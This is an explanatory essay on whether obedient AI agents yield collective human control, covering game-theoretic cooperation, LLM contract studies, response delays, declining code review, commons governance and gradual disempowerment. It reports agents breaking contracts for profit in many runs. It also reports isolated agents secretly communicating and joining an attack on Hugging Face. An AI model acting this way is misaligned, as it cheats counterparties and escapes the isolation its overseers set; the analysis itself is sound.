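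The players may not need a court if they can read each other's instructions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a game in which each player submits a program to play for her, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both then cooperate and get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and she gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is in what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. He showed that such programs can support any outcome that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself.

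Ten farmers could use the same idea. Each pump controller would limit pumping only if all ten controllers ran the same program. A farmer who switched to another program would set off heavy pumping on all ten farms, so she would have no reason to switch.

This simple rule is fragile, because one extra comma makes two programs different. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other will cooperate too. The players must still settle on such a program, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Today's AI models are poorly suited to reading each other this way, because nobody can tell what a model will do by inspecting its billions of numerical settings. The farmers' AIs could instead hand the pumps over to a short program that they can all read, but they would need some guarantee that this program really controlled the pumps.

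A public mediator does a similar job without requiring anyone to read code. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both hand their decision to it, and that if only one does, it will defect for that player. Handing over the decision is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player does the same.

Tewolde and colleagues compared four arrangements for sustaining cooperation: mediators, contracts, repeated play against the same partner, and reputation, where players meet new partners but can see their records. They proved that all four can sustain results that everyone prefers to the original equilibrium. They then tested six language models in four social dilemmas. Without any of these arrangements, all six defected throughout. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation between capable models, while cooperation from repeated play dropped sharply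 when the models met a variety of partners.

The models mostly explained their decisions by self-interest. Cooperation also increased when the researchers simulated a population in which successful models became more common. These results give the inference some support, because they suggest that obedient AIs can cooperate even when their principals are selfish. But the researchers provided the mediators and enforced the contracts.

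### Writing agreements and keeping them

AIs also have to write contracts that work. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player had to use up a chip of its colour, and apart from two green chips, one player had only red chips and the other only blue. They could promise to supply the chips for each other's moves, but on average they failed to honour 32% of these promises. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

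Some pairs could first negotiate a contract. In one version, a program transferred the agreed chips automatically. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language and a separate model determined what it covered. The table shows how often both players reached the goal on boards where neither could reach it alone.

| Type of agreement | Both reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
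| Contract as a program | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

Across all boards, contracts written as programs raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares but seem to have made the players less willing to trade further. Players often cited the contract as a reason to refuse more trades, even though they still needed some. The players were 2025 models that played only against copies of themselves, mostly once per board, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

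Contracts are much less reliable if nobody enforces them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks while prices changed and food spoiled. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine model pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The agents rarely included terms for what to do if something went wrong.

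The agents also broke contracts for profit. When the other side kept its word, they cheated in 16% to 90% of runs, and making the contract easier to keep did not reduce the cheating. Instructions not to cheat, or incentives to comply, lowered the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned less.

An AI that breaks a contract may be obeying its principal. If she wants as much profit as possible and nobody will punish her, she may intend it to cheat. Making AIs more obedient therefore does not make their agreements more reliable, and a principal who wants others to trust her AI may need a way to stop herself from telling it to cheat.

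### Unequal starting positions

On half of the boards in Wyse and colleagues' study, the red player could reach the goal alone and the blue player could not. Without trade, perfect play would earn red 70 points and blue 0. If blue needs just one red chip for a shortest route and trades two blue chips for it, red can finish with 75 points and blue with 65. Yet without contracts, no model reached a result on these boards that left both players better off than they would have been alone.

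When the pairs could write contracts as programs, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, and the stronger player's did not change significantly. The contracts often covered the same number of moves for each player, so the stronger player got little in return for its better position. An AI that pursued its principal's interests more skilfully would have demanded more in return. Some did when contracts could transfer points directly, and on 39% of these boards only one player received any points from the other.

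The choice of model affects the terms too. In the supply negotiations, buyers got about 40% of the gain when both sides used an OpenAI model, 50% with Google's models and 70% with Alibaba's. The researchers also told each agent how patient to be, and this affected the terms even more. Any principal can tell its AI to be patient, even if the principal needs a deal soon. If both sides tell their AIs to be very patient, neither gains an advantage, and the talks may take longer.

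### When a bargain amounts to collective control

A good bargain leaves everyone who signs it better off than they would be without it. People with no AI bargaining for them, like the guesthouse owner, may get nothing from it. Even a bargain that includes everyone does not necessarily give them collective control. They have that only if the outcome would have been different had they jointly intended something different.

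Bargaining can meet that requirement. Suppose all ten farmers sign an enforceable contract to keep the water table 20 metres below ground. If they later agree they want the old marsh back, they can tell their AIs to change the contract to 15 metres, and the water will rise. This gives them the control they lacked under the benevolent caretaker.

This depends on the farmers knowing about the contract. Their AIs might use the farmers' accounts to work out an excellent deal and sign it without telling them. All ten farmers would be richer, but none would have decided how much water to keep, and they could hardly ask to change an agreement they had never heard of.

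Collective control also depends on a contract that no single farmer can escape but that all of them together can change. A program that nobody can alter is very good at stopping cheats, but it would keep holding the water at 20 metres even after all ten farmers had voted for 15.

Bargaining is least like collective control when people disagree. Suppose nine of ten farmers want to flood a marsh, and the tenth would lose $3,000 if they did. If any change needs all ten signatures, the nine have to buy her consent. If each will pay up to $300, they can raise only $2,700, and the marsh stays dry. If they were richer and each would pay $500, they could raise $4,500 and flood it. The nine want the same thing in both cases, but the outcome depends on how much money they have. If the ten had agreed beforehand to settle such questions by majority vote, the marsh would flood in both cases, and they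 could decide separately whether to compensate the tenth farmer.

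## When events move faster than people can notice and respond

Even if the ten farmers settle every question about the aquifer by majority vote, they control the water only if they notice a problem and vote on it in time. Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, which they say takes a working control loop. In such a loop, a system senses what is happening around it, decides what to do, intervenes, then senses what has changed and repeats the process. A thermostat does this with a thermometer and a heater, and a political party does it with polls and campaigns. The party can lose an election because its polls predate the latest scandal.

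### A fast loop inside a slow one

A farmer can correct her own AI very quickly. If her pump keeps her awake, she tells the AI and the noise stops. The ten farmers together respond much more slowly to changes in the aquifer, because nobody has the job of watching their total pumping and nobody can correct it alone. Suppose the district measures the water table once a year and publishes the result two months later, and the farmers need six months to agree on a limit and give a month's notice before it applies. The latest published reading is eight months old on average, so the average response delay is 15 months, however promptly their AIs obey.

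A loop also needs enough different responses. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used the word "variety" for the number of states a system can be in. Suppose 12 different disturbances can hit a system, and any given response produces a different result for each disturbance. Three available responses can narrow the 12 results to four at best, and holding the result steady takes 12 responses. This is an example of Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues extend to time. For example, a powerful heater will not keep a room warm if its thermostat takes only one reading a year.

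A response counts towards people's variety only if they would agree to use it. AI can add to these responses, for instance by letting someone who cannot program write software, but it can also add to the disturbances. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts, which face fake evidence that is easy to generate but hard to check. AI-written papers have also put so much strain on one large research archive that it now accepts survey articles and position papers in computer science only after peer review. The archive had moderators who could see the influx and change its policy, but Chin and colleagues point out that humanity as a whole has no designed control loop.

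### How much delay a growing problem allows

Suppose the farmers' AIs keep finding profitable new uses for water. Let *x* be the amount by which total pumping exceeds what rain puts back. Left alone, this excess grows at a rate *a*. The farmers push back with strength *k*, but in proportion to the excess of a time τ ago:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax*(*t*) − *kx*(*t* − τ)

Without a delay, the excess shrinks whenever *k* is larger than *a*. With one, the farmers may still be cutting back because of an excess they have already removed, and then ease off too long once it returns. The borderline is the case in which the excess swings up and down forever without growing or shrinking, so that *x* = cos ω*t*. Putting this into the equation gives two conditions:

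*a* = *k* cos ωτ

ω = *k* sin ωτ

Dividing the second by the first gives ω/*a* = tan ωτ, and therefore

*a*τ = ωτ / tan ωτ

The tangent of an angle between zero and a right angle is larger than the angle in radians, so the right-hand side is less than 1. However strongly the farmers respond, they can stabilise the excess only if the delay is shorter than 1/*a*. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves this limit and shows that stronger responses tolerate less delay.

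A problem that grows at rate *a* doubles in a time of 0.69/*a*, so the limit is about 1.44 doubling times. That is 13 months if the excess doubles every nine months, and just over four months if it doubles every three. The farmers need 15 months, so they are too slow in both cases.

| Strength of response, *k*/*a* | Longest delay if the problem doubles every 9 months | Longest delay if it doubles every 3 months |
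|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 12.2 months | 4.1 months |
| 1.5 | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 2 | 7.9 months | 2.6 months |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |

People who notice a problem late are tempted to respond forcefully, but the delay makes a forceful response more likely to overshoot. A gentler response is less likely to overshoot after the same delay, though it takes longer to work.

In practice the limit is tighter, because nobody knows exactly how large an effect a measure will have. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, calculates that the delay in responding must be below about a quarter of the doubling time to leave a reasonable safety margin. For a problem that doubles every nine months, that is about two months. Just before lockdowns took effect in China, Italy, France and the UK, Covid cases were doubling every four to six days,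 and a new measure took 9 to 12 days to show up in the reported figures. Governments therefore had little hope of holding the epidemic at a chosen level by tightening and loosening restrictions.

Governments could still suppress the epidemic. A strict enough lockdown turns growth into decline, and a government that keeps it in place does not need to fine-tune it. The equation above does not cover this option because a lockdown changes the growth rate. But suppression has to start while the problem still looks small. Casella estimates that reported active cases in Italy peaked at eight times their level at the start of the lockdown.

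### Growth in AI and the pace of law

Whether people can respond to AI in time depends on what is growing. Microsoft's estimate of the number of people who use AI rose by about 5% in a quarter. At that rate, the number would double in three and a half years, and people would have about five years to respond to a problem that grew at the same rate.

Use of AI inside a single company can grow much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. Monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, doubling about every two months. For a problem that grew at the same rate, the limit would be three months. However, part of the growth in spending came from developers giving up another tool, and the number of code changes doubled only about every eight months. These figures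 don't measure harm, and such growth can't continue indefinitely.

Laws can take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Anything that doubled every nine months would have grown twentyfold in that time. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft lacked.

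Governments can act much faster when they see an emergency. The UK announced its first full lockdown on 23 March 2020 and had it in effect three days later. But people were already dying by then, which made the emergency obvious, and the country had a government with the power to act. When a harm is slow and spread across many countries, the emergency is less obvious and no single government has the power to deal with all of it.

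### Forecasts in place of speed

There is a good reply to the whole argument from delay, which is that people can respond to where a problem is going instead of where it was. Kunisch and Rodrigues use this method to overcome a known delay. The farmers would forecast the excess 15 months ahead, taking into account any cuts they had already agreed but not yet made, and respond to the forecast. If it was exactly right, the excess would follow

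d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *k*)*x*

as though there were no delay, and any *k* larger than *a* would do.

The forecast has to be accurate, however, because small errors about growth become large ones over a long delay. If the farmers think the excess doubles every 12 months when it doubles every nine, they will expect it to be 2.4 times as large after 15 months, but it will be 3.2 times as large. If they think it doubles every four months when it doubles every three, they will expect it to be 13 times as large over the same period, but it will be 32 times as large.

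People also need to know how long their own response will take, which is hard to predict when the response is a negotiation. Engineers study a version of this problem in which a single controller must handle every delay up to some maximum. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) examines how large that maximum can be when the system is unstable.

Forecasting in general has a decent record. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, the average of many people's predictions often beats the experts, and a few "superforecasters" consistently beat that average. Experts are often poor forecasters in their own field. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites research in which help from language models made human forecasters 23% more accurate, and models have become much more capable since.

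The benchmarks for AI forecasters include questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. These questions soon have clear answers, and the forecast does not affect them. It may take years to find out how AI affects employment or elections, and a warning may never come true if it leads a government to act. Good scores on questions like those about chess and podcasts are therefore weak evidence that AI forecasters can predict AI's effects on society.

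Expert forecasts of how fast AI will advance have changed considerably within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares surveys of when researchers expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The median date was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The paper leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or were following an old habit of predicting that it is 15 to 25 years away. Forecasts of social effects have to get both the technology and people's reactions to it right.

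The farmers have an easier task because they only need to forecast as far ahead as their response delay. Speed and foresight can partly substitute for each other, but responding faster also makes forecasting easier, since halving the delay halves how far ahead the farmers have to forecast.

### What people stop checking

The company that He and colleagues studied is a test of whether people can keep up when AI doubles their output. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026 their average had risen from 21 a month to 44. Developers undid somewhat more changes, but not a larger share of them. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

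This is real evidence against the idea that faster work must get out of hand. What changed was who checked it.

| Share of code changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. A developer also has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, so less checking could itself keep the number of reversals low.

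This was a favourable case for control, since one executive could see the total and change the target at any time. Even so, the company had chosen to track the number of completed changes, which did not show that human review was declining.

The same thing seems to be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. For changes that did show signs of AI use, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. Counting reviews alone would miss most of the decline in scrutiny, because by June 2026 people wrote less than half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024, even on changes with no sign of AI use.

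### Harms that people can and cannot undo

Developers can usually undo a software change by restoring the previous version. Some business decisions are nearly as easy to reverse. The payments company Klarna used an AI assistant for two thirds of its customer service chats and cut its workforce. It later admitted it had gone too far and started hiring people again. Chin and colleagues treat this as a loss of capacity, but it also shows that the company could still notice a mistake and correct it, though slowly.

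With harms like these, delay wastes time and money, but people can still reach the goal. Even so, the losses can be large. If total damage doubles every nine months, half of it occurred in the latest nine months.

Other harms have a point of no return. Chin and colleagues use the example of the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. Aquifers can have one too, because when people pump out too much water, layers of clay may compact and never hold as much again. Suppose this happens once the excess reaches eight times its present level. If the excess doubles every nine months, the farmers have 27 months, enough for a response that takes 15. If it doubles every three months, they have nine, and their limit on pumping comes into force six months too late.

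It therefore makes sense to act on weaker evidence when a harm is permanent, but people often don't know where the point of no return is until they have passed it.

People may also lose the ability to correct what goes wrong. Chin and colleagues cite a study in which continuous use of AI contributed to doctors detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, less often when they examined the bowel with a camera. Doctors may need much longer to recover a skill than the minute it can take a hospital to switch off an AI.

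### AI monitors and who decides

AI can shorten the delay considerably. If the farmers' AIs measured the water table every hour and reported it at once, the farmers would no longer lose eight months to old readings. Their response delay would fall from 15 months to seven, most of which is the time they take to agree. Seven months is short enough to control an excess that doubles every nine months, if they respond at up to about twice the growth rate, but too long for one that doubles every three months.

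The farmers could save that time by agreeing on a rule in advance. For example, they might vote that all ten AIs must cut pumping by a fifth whenever the water falls below 20 metres. The AIs would then respond within the hour, and the farmers would still have decided what happens. The exchange that paused trading during the 2010 Flash Crash was following a rule of this kind. A standing rule keeps people in control as long as they understand it, can see when it takes effect and can change it.

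But the rule only covers the problems the farmers thought of. If salt water starts seeping into the aquifer while the level stays above 20 metres, the rule does nothing. This is another example of Ashby's law, and the obvious remedy is to let the AIs decide how to handle surprises. The more the farmers leave to the AIs' judgment, the closer they come to having a caretaker who looks after the water regardless of what the farmers decide.

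In a milder arrangement, AIs recommend and people approve. Among the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% checked whether an AI's comments on code were valid. But a quarter also used AI to choose which parts of a change to look at, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments by itself. Someone who checks only what an AI points out can make decisions only about those parts of the code.

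Chin and colleagues warn that people often defer to AI recommendations, especially under time pressure. They also cite research on tools for spotting misinformation. The tools helped at first, but after long use people were worse at spotting misinformation without them.

The farmers could protect themselves by letting the AIs respond to a surprise on their own for only two weeks, after which pumping returns to normal unless a majority votes otherwise. This would stop the salt while the farmers arranged a meeting. It would also show them how much they were deciding. If they approved every extension without asking why, their vote would add little to what the AIs had already chosen.

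## Whether institutions can supply the missing control

Even before AI, people's separate choices did not add up to collective control. Farmers drained aquifers, and careful drivers still collided at crossroads until there were rules about who had to give way. Societies handle such problems through laws, taxes, elections and shared rules. Someone who infers collective human control from obedient AIs can therefore concede most of the failures described so far, and argue that individual control only has to cover what individuals decide because institutions govern the rest.

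The reply works if the right institutions exist. Suppose a group wants control over a range of outcomes, such as every water level between 10 and 30 metres below ground. A procedure gives the group that control if it meets three requirements for every outcome *x* in the range:

1. It answers to the people affected. If they jointly intend *x*, it produces a decision *d* in favour of *x*.
2. It is binding. The decision applies to every principal whose actions matter, including those who voted against it or never agreed to take part.
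3. It has real power over the part of the outcome that people share. When each AI does the best it can for its principal under *d*, the outcome function *g* yields *x*.

The benevolent caretaker had power over every pump but was not accountable to the farmers. A show of hands reflects the farmers' wishes, but nobody has to follow the result. A village council may be accountable to the farmers and able to make binding decisions, yet still have no power over a river that a city upstream is emptying.

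The third requirement depends on details such as how often cheats get caught. On the aquifer, heavy pumping earns a farmer $4,000 after subtracting her own share of the damage. A fine of $5,000 makes restraint her best choice if the district always catches her. If it catches her only half the time, her AI will expect to pay $2,500 on average and will pump heavily. The fine would then have to exceed $8,000 to deter it.

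### Ostrom's lasting commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described procedures that communities had used for centuries to manage shared meadows, forests and irrigation canals. These communities managed without a state takeover or division into private property, although many economists assumed that people would ruin a shared resource without one or the other. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter.

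The lasting communities shared several features. Everyone knew who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and most users could help change them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and users could settle disputes cheaply. Governments let the communities run their own affairs, and large systems consisted of small groups nested inside bigger ones.

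Ostrom also studied a case much like that of the ten farmers, the Raymond Basin aquifer near Los Angeles. In 1937 the city of Pasadena sued the other large pumpers, and nearly all of them then agreed to cut their pumping in proportion. One company refused to sign, and the court imposed the cut on it anyway. Voluntary agreements between AI agents cannot bind a party that refuses to sign, which is why each farmer could gain by holding out.

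AI would make some of these features easier to achieve. Meters on every well could make detection almost certain, and a fine slightly above $4,000 would then be enough. But small first penalties probably worked partly because people were embarrassed to be caught by their neighbours. An AI that maximizes only its farmer's profit will treat a $100 fine as a cost of $100. A community that delegates to such AIs may therefore need harsher penalties than earlier generations did.

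The communities were also fairly small. Ostrom's main cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people and lay within a single country.

### Votes that hide what people want

A procedure that answers to people has to find out what they want. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner from three or more options, where each option can win and voters may rank the options in any order. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences.

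For example, when the irrigation board votes between the canal and the basin, and then between the winner and the refund, sincere voting produces the refund, Rosa's last choice. If she instead votes in the first round for the basin, her second choice, it wins with her vote and Sam's, and then beats the refund with the same two votes. The minutes record a majority for the basin over the canal, although a majority prefers the canal.

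To do this, Rosa has to predict how the others will vote. People often can't, but an AI with detailed information about the district might be able to, and an obedient one would give her its prediction. If only some voters have such an AI, they gain influence and the other voters lose some.

The theorem does not show that strategic voting is common or that it ruins elections. One person's vote rarely changes the result in a large electorate, and majority voting between two options gives nobody a reason to lie. The theorem also assumes that people may rank the options in any order. When their preferences follow a pattern, some voting rules give them no reason to lie even with more than two options. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tariq want pumping limits of 12, 18 and 30 units, and each likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite. If the board adopts the average, 20, Rosa can pull it down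 to 16 by claiming to want 0. If it adopts the middle proposal, 18, claiming 0 changes nothing, and naming a figure above 18 could only make the result worse for her. A district can therefore protect itself to some extent by choosing its questions and voting rules carefully.

### Why institutions have served people

Even if a powerful institution has good rules, it needs a reason to keep following them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have answered to people partly because they needed people, and that AI could remove this need. Their argument has six steps.

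The argument's first step is the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though neither completely nor automatically. The second is that they do so for two reasons. People control these systems explicitly, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thought, a dependence that is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

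People can buy coffee because other people earn a living growing, shipping and serving it, and the buyers mostly earn their money by working too. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Cultures need people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them.

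The third step is that both kinds of influence weaken if AI does the work. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers. Consumers without wages have less to spend, and an automated police force does not sympathise with protesters. Elections may continue, but a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or cooperation has less reason to care about the result.

Fourth, these systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Fifth, the systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. Finally, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder version, in which people are comfortable but no longer control anything, from an extreme one in which they cannot secure land, energy or food. They think the extreme version could lead to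 human extinction.

All of this could happen without any AI disobeying. Institutions could still meet two of the three requirements, by being binding and powerful, but stop answering to people.

The best evidence for the third step comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it may matter that it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners are another partial counterexample, since they keep their votes and considerable influence after they stop working. But they live among workers who expect to grow old, and people would not have that protection in a society where hardly anyone worked.

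### When one system is supposed to rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a state can restrain the economy or that public opinion can restrain the state.

The influence of government and public attitudes on companies can also run the other way. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

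State intervention may also shift power to the state instead of returning it to people. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. An automation tax that funded payments to displaced workers would carry some of this risk. Similarly, a state that protected people from manipulative AI culture would gain power over what they read and believe.

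Third, the same incentives act on all three systems at once. Companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors, states to keep up with rivals, and individuals because it helps them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting what AIs may own or decide, improving democratic procedures, and studying how a whole society of people and AIs could serve human interests. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence.

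### Shareholders, politicians and concentrated power

Critics of the paper doubt that everyone would lose power. Shareholders already know little about what their companies do, yet still profit from them. If AIs ran the companies, shareholders could keep collecting the profits and spending them as they liked. Anyone who claims that everyone would lose power has to explain how shareholders would lose theirs.

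The paper's reply is that owners and executives already have less control over their companies than they appear to. It also cites the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. That example is a good reason to doubt that today's owners will keep their share of power. However, the aristocrats lost theirs to other people, which is closer to what the critics expect.

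The critics also argue that if people were going hungry while the economy served machines, a candidate could win by promising to stop it. The authors reply that politicians already leave harmful systems in place, and that leaders who pause to consult people may lose to rivals who let AIs decide. One author imagines a government that uses a very capable AI internally while factions compete to edit its instructions. It ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and most people never regain their influence.

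Many critics think power is more likely to end up with a few people than with nobody. The authors accept that the paper could have covered this case, but say the two outcomes are hard to tell apart when change is slow. For example, a founder who expands her company to stay ahead of competitors is also accumulating power. They add that most AIs will work for companies and states, which serve people less faithfully than they appear to.

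The critics have a fairly strong case against the claim that humanity as a whole will lose power, particularly because the paper offers no detailed story in which each step is plausible. Their arguments give much weaker support to the claim that humans will keep collective control, because rule by a few people would not provide it.

Another objection is that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, as the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If progress stalled while companies and states still needed many human workers, people would keep some of the leverage they lose in these scenarios.

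### Offices built for human effort

Institutions that still need people can also stop answering to them. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that this could happen with current AI, even if every system does what its user intends. They describe government as a loop, every part of which AI can damage: institutions take in people's demands, process them, and return decisions that people can challenge.

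Public offices have relied on the effort of writing a comment, filing an appeal or requesting a record to keep submissions to a number their staff could read. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. With AI, one person can produce thousands of different, plausible submissions with almost no effort. Each sender gains by submitting more, but together they slow the office down for everyone.

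Even a filter that removes most AI-generated comments can leave them in the majority. Suppose 1,000 people each write a comment on a proposed rule and one campaigner's AI adds 99,000. A filter that removes 95% of the generated comments and wrongly removes 5% of the genuine ones leaves 4,950 generated comments and 950 genuine ones. More than four fifths of the comments the staff read still come from the campaigner, and the staff never see the comments from 50 of the 1,000 people.

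Text can also be both genuine and generated, as when a farmer has an AI draft her objection to a new well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest ways for people to prove that they are real without revealing who they are, so that an office could limit submissions per person. If offices instead charge fees or demand complicated forms, people with less money and time will drop out first.

AI can also make decisions harder to challenge. An AI's stated reasons may not match how it reached its decision, it may decide millions of cases, and trade secrets may keep investigators from examining it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose "Institutional Safety Levels", which base safeguards on what an AI is used for. If a court that used AI for research memos began using it for bail recommendations, the court would automatically have to tell the people affected, keep full records, require human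 approval, and offer a way to appeal.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI leaves societies years to adapt instead of decades. They are replying to some people's expectation that societies will adapt by themselves, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Their Maricopa example shows that such offices are easy to overload, but not how much AI has added to the load, because the activists overloaded the office without advanced AI.

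### Rules for populations of agents

Agents may need institutions of their own. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) starts from the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions, in effect creating an institution that no person had chosen, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

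Törnberg proposes seven principles, partly based on Ostrom's work. One is that those who benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it. In a journal for AI researchers, for example, an agent's operator would earn credits for the agent's reviews and spend them to submit its papers. Other principles call for independent judgements, a right of appeal and ways to correct mistakes. Human institutions often rely on reputation, but an agent with a bad reputation can return as a fresh copy. Törnberg therefore wants to hold the people or organisations that operate the agents responsible.

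Ostrom distinguished between everyday rules, the rules for making them, and the rules about who has authority in the first place. Applied to the aquifer, this distinction could leave the AIs to decide which pump runs at which hour, while the farmers decide the overall limit and who may vote on it. Törnberg likewise wants people to set agents' purposes and acceptable risks, and adds that those people must answer to everyone affected.

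Software can enforce some rules more strictly than people can. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts a document, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without being able to open the sources, a restriction that a human reviewer might ignore. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabrication. Drafts that eventually passed took 4.3 rounds on average. The study had no comparison group, all the agents used one family of models, and the system itself wrote the paper under human direction, so the results mainly show that the approach is worth testing.

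Großmann reports a proposal by Truong and colleagues to test whether rules, monitoring, penalties and repair mechanisms keep agents from overusing shared computing resources. Such work could make groups of agents more reliable for any institution that uses them, but it does not give the people affected a say unless someone builds that in. For example, a company could use a well-governed group of agents to raise prices for its customers.

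### The proposed Manchester Compact

Many effects of AI cross borders, where no court can do what the Californian court did to the company that refused to sign. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

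- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know the risks, and developers are open about them and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

As announced, the Compact would not bind states to anything specific. Its second and third guardrails imply that governments should make developers report incidents and accept inspections, but the announcement mentions no treaty, penalty or enforcing body. G20 declarations are political commitments, so these duties would need later laws or treaties to become binding. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting,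 in Miami.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government also wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Waiting may avoid a clash between national and international rules, but it makes British legislation depend on how fast other countries move.

The first guardrail is mostly about obedience. Meeting it would be a considerable achievement, since the AI Security Institute has warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). But "what people want" could mean what each user wants, and ten AIs that met this standard could still drain the aquifer. Burnham's statement that elected governments must shape AI's future comes closer to collective control, though none of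 the four guardrails gives those governments a way to decide jointly.

Any agreement also has to include the countries that matter most. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. If only some states accept costly limits, Kulveit and colleagues warn, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence. The states that accept limits would be in the position of the six farmers who signed while the other four pumped.

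The number of states that have to agree may be small, however. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that most countries cannot train the most advanced models, and that a few suppliers control the necessary chips and computing services. An agreement among the governments with power over those suppliers could therefore restrain most leading developers. But people in most other countries would then live under rules on which their governments had no vote.
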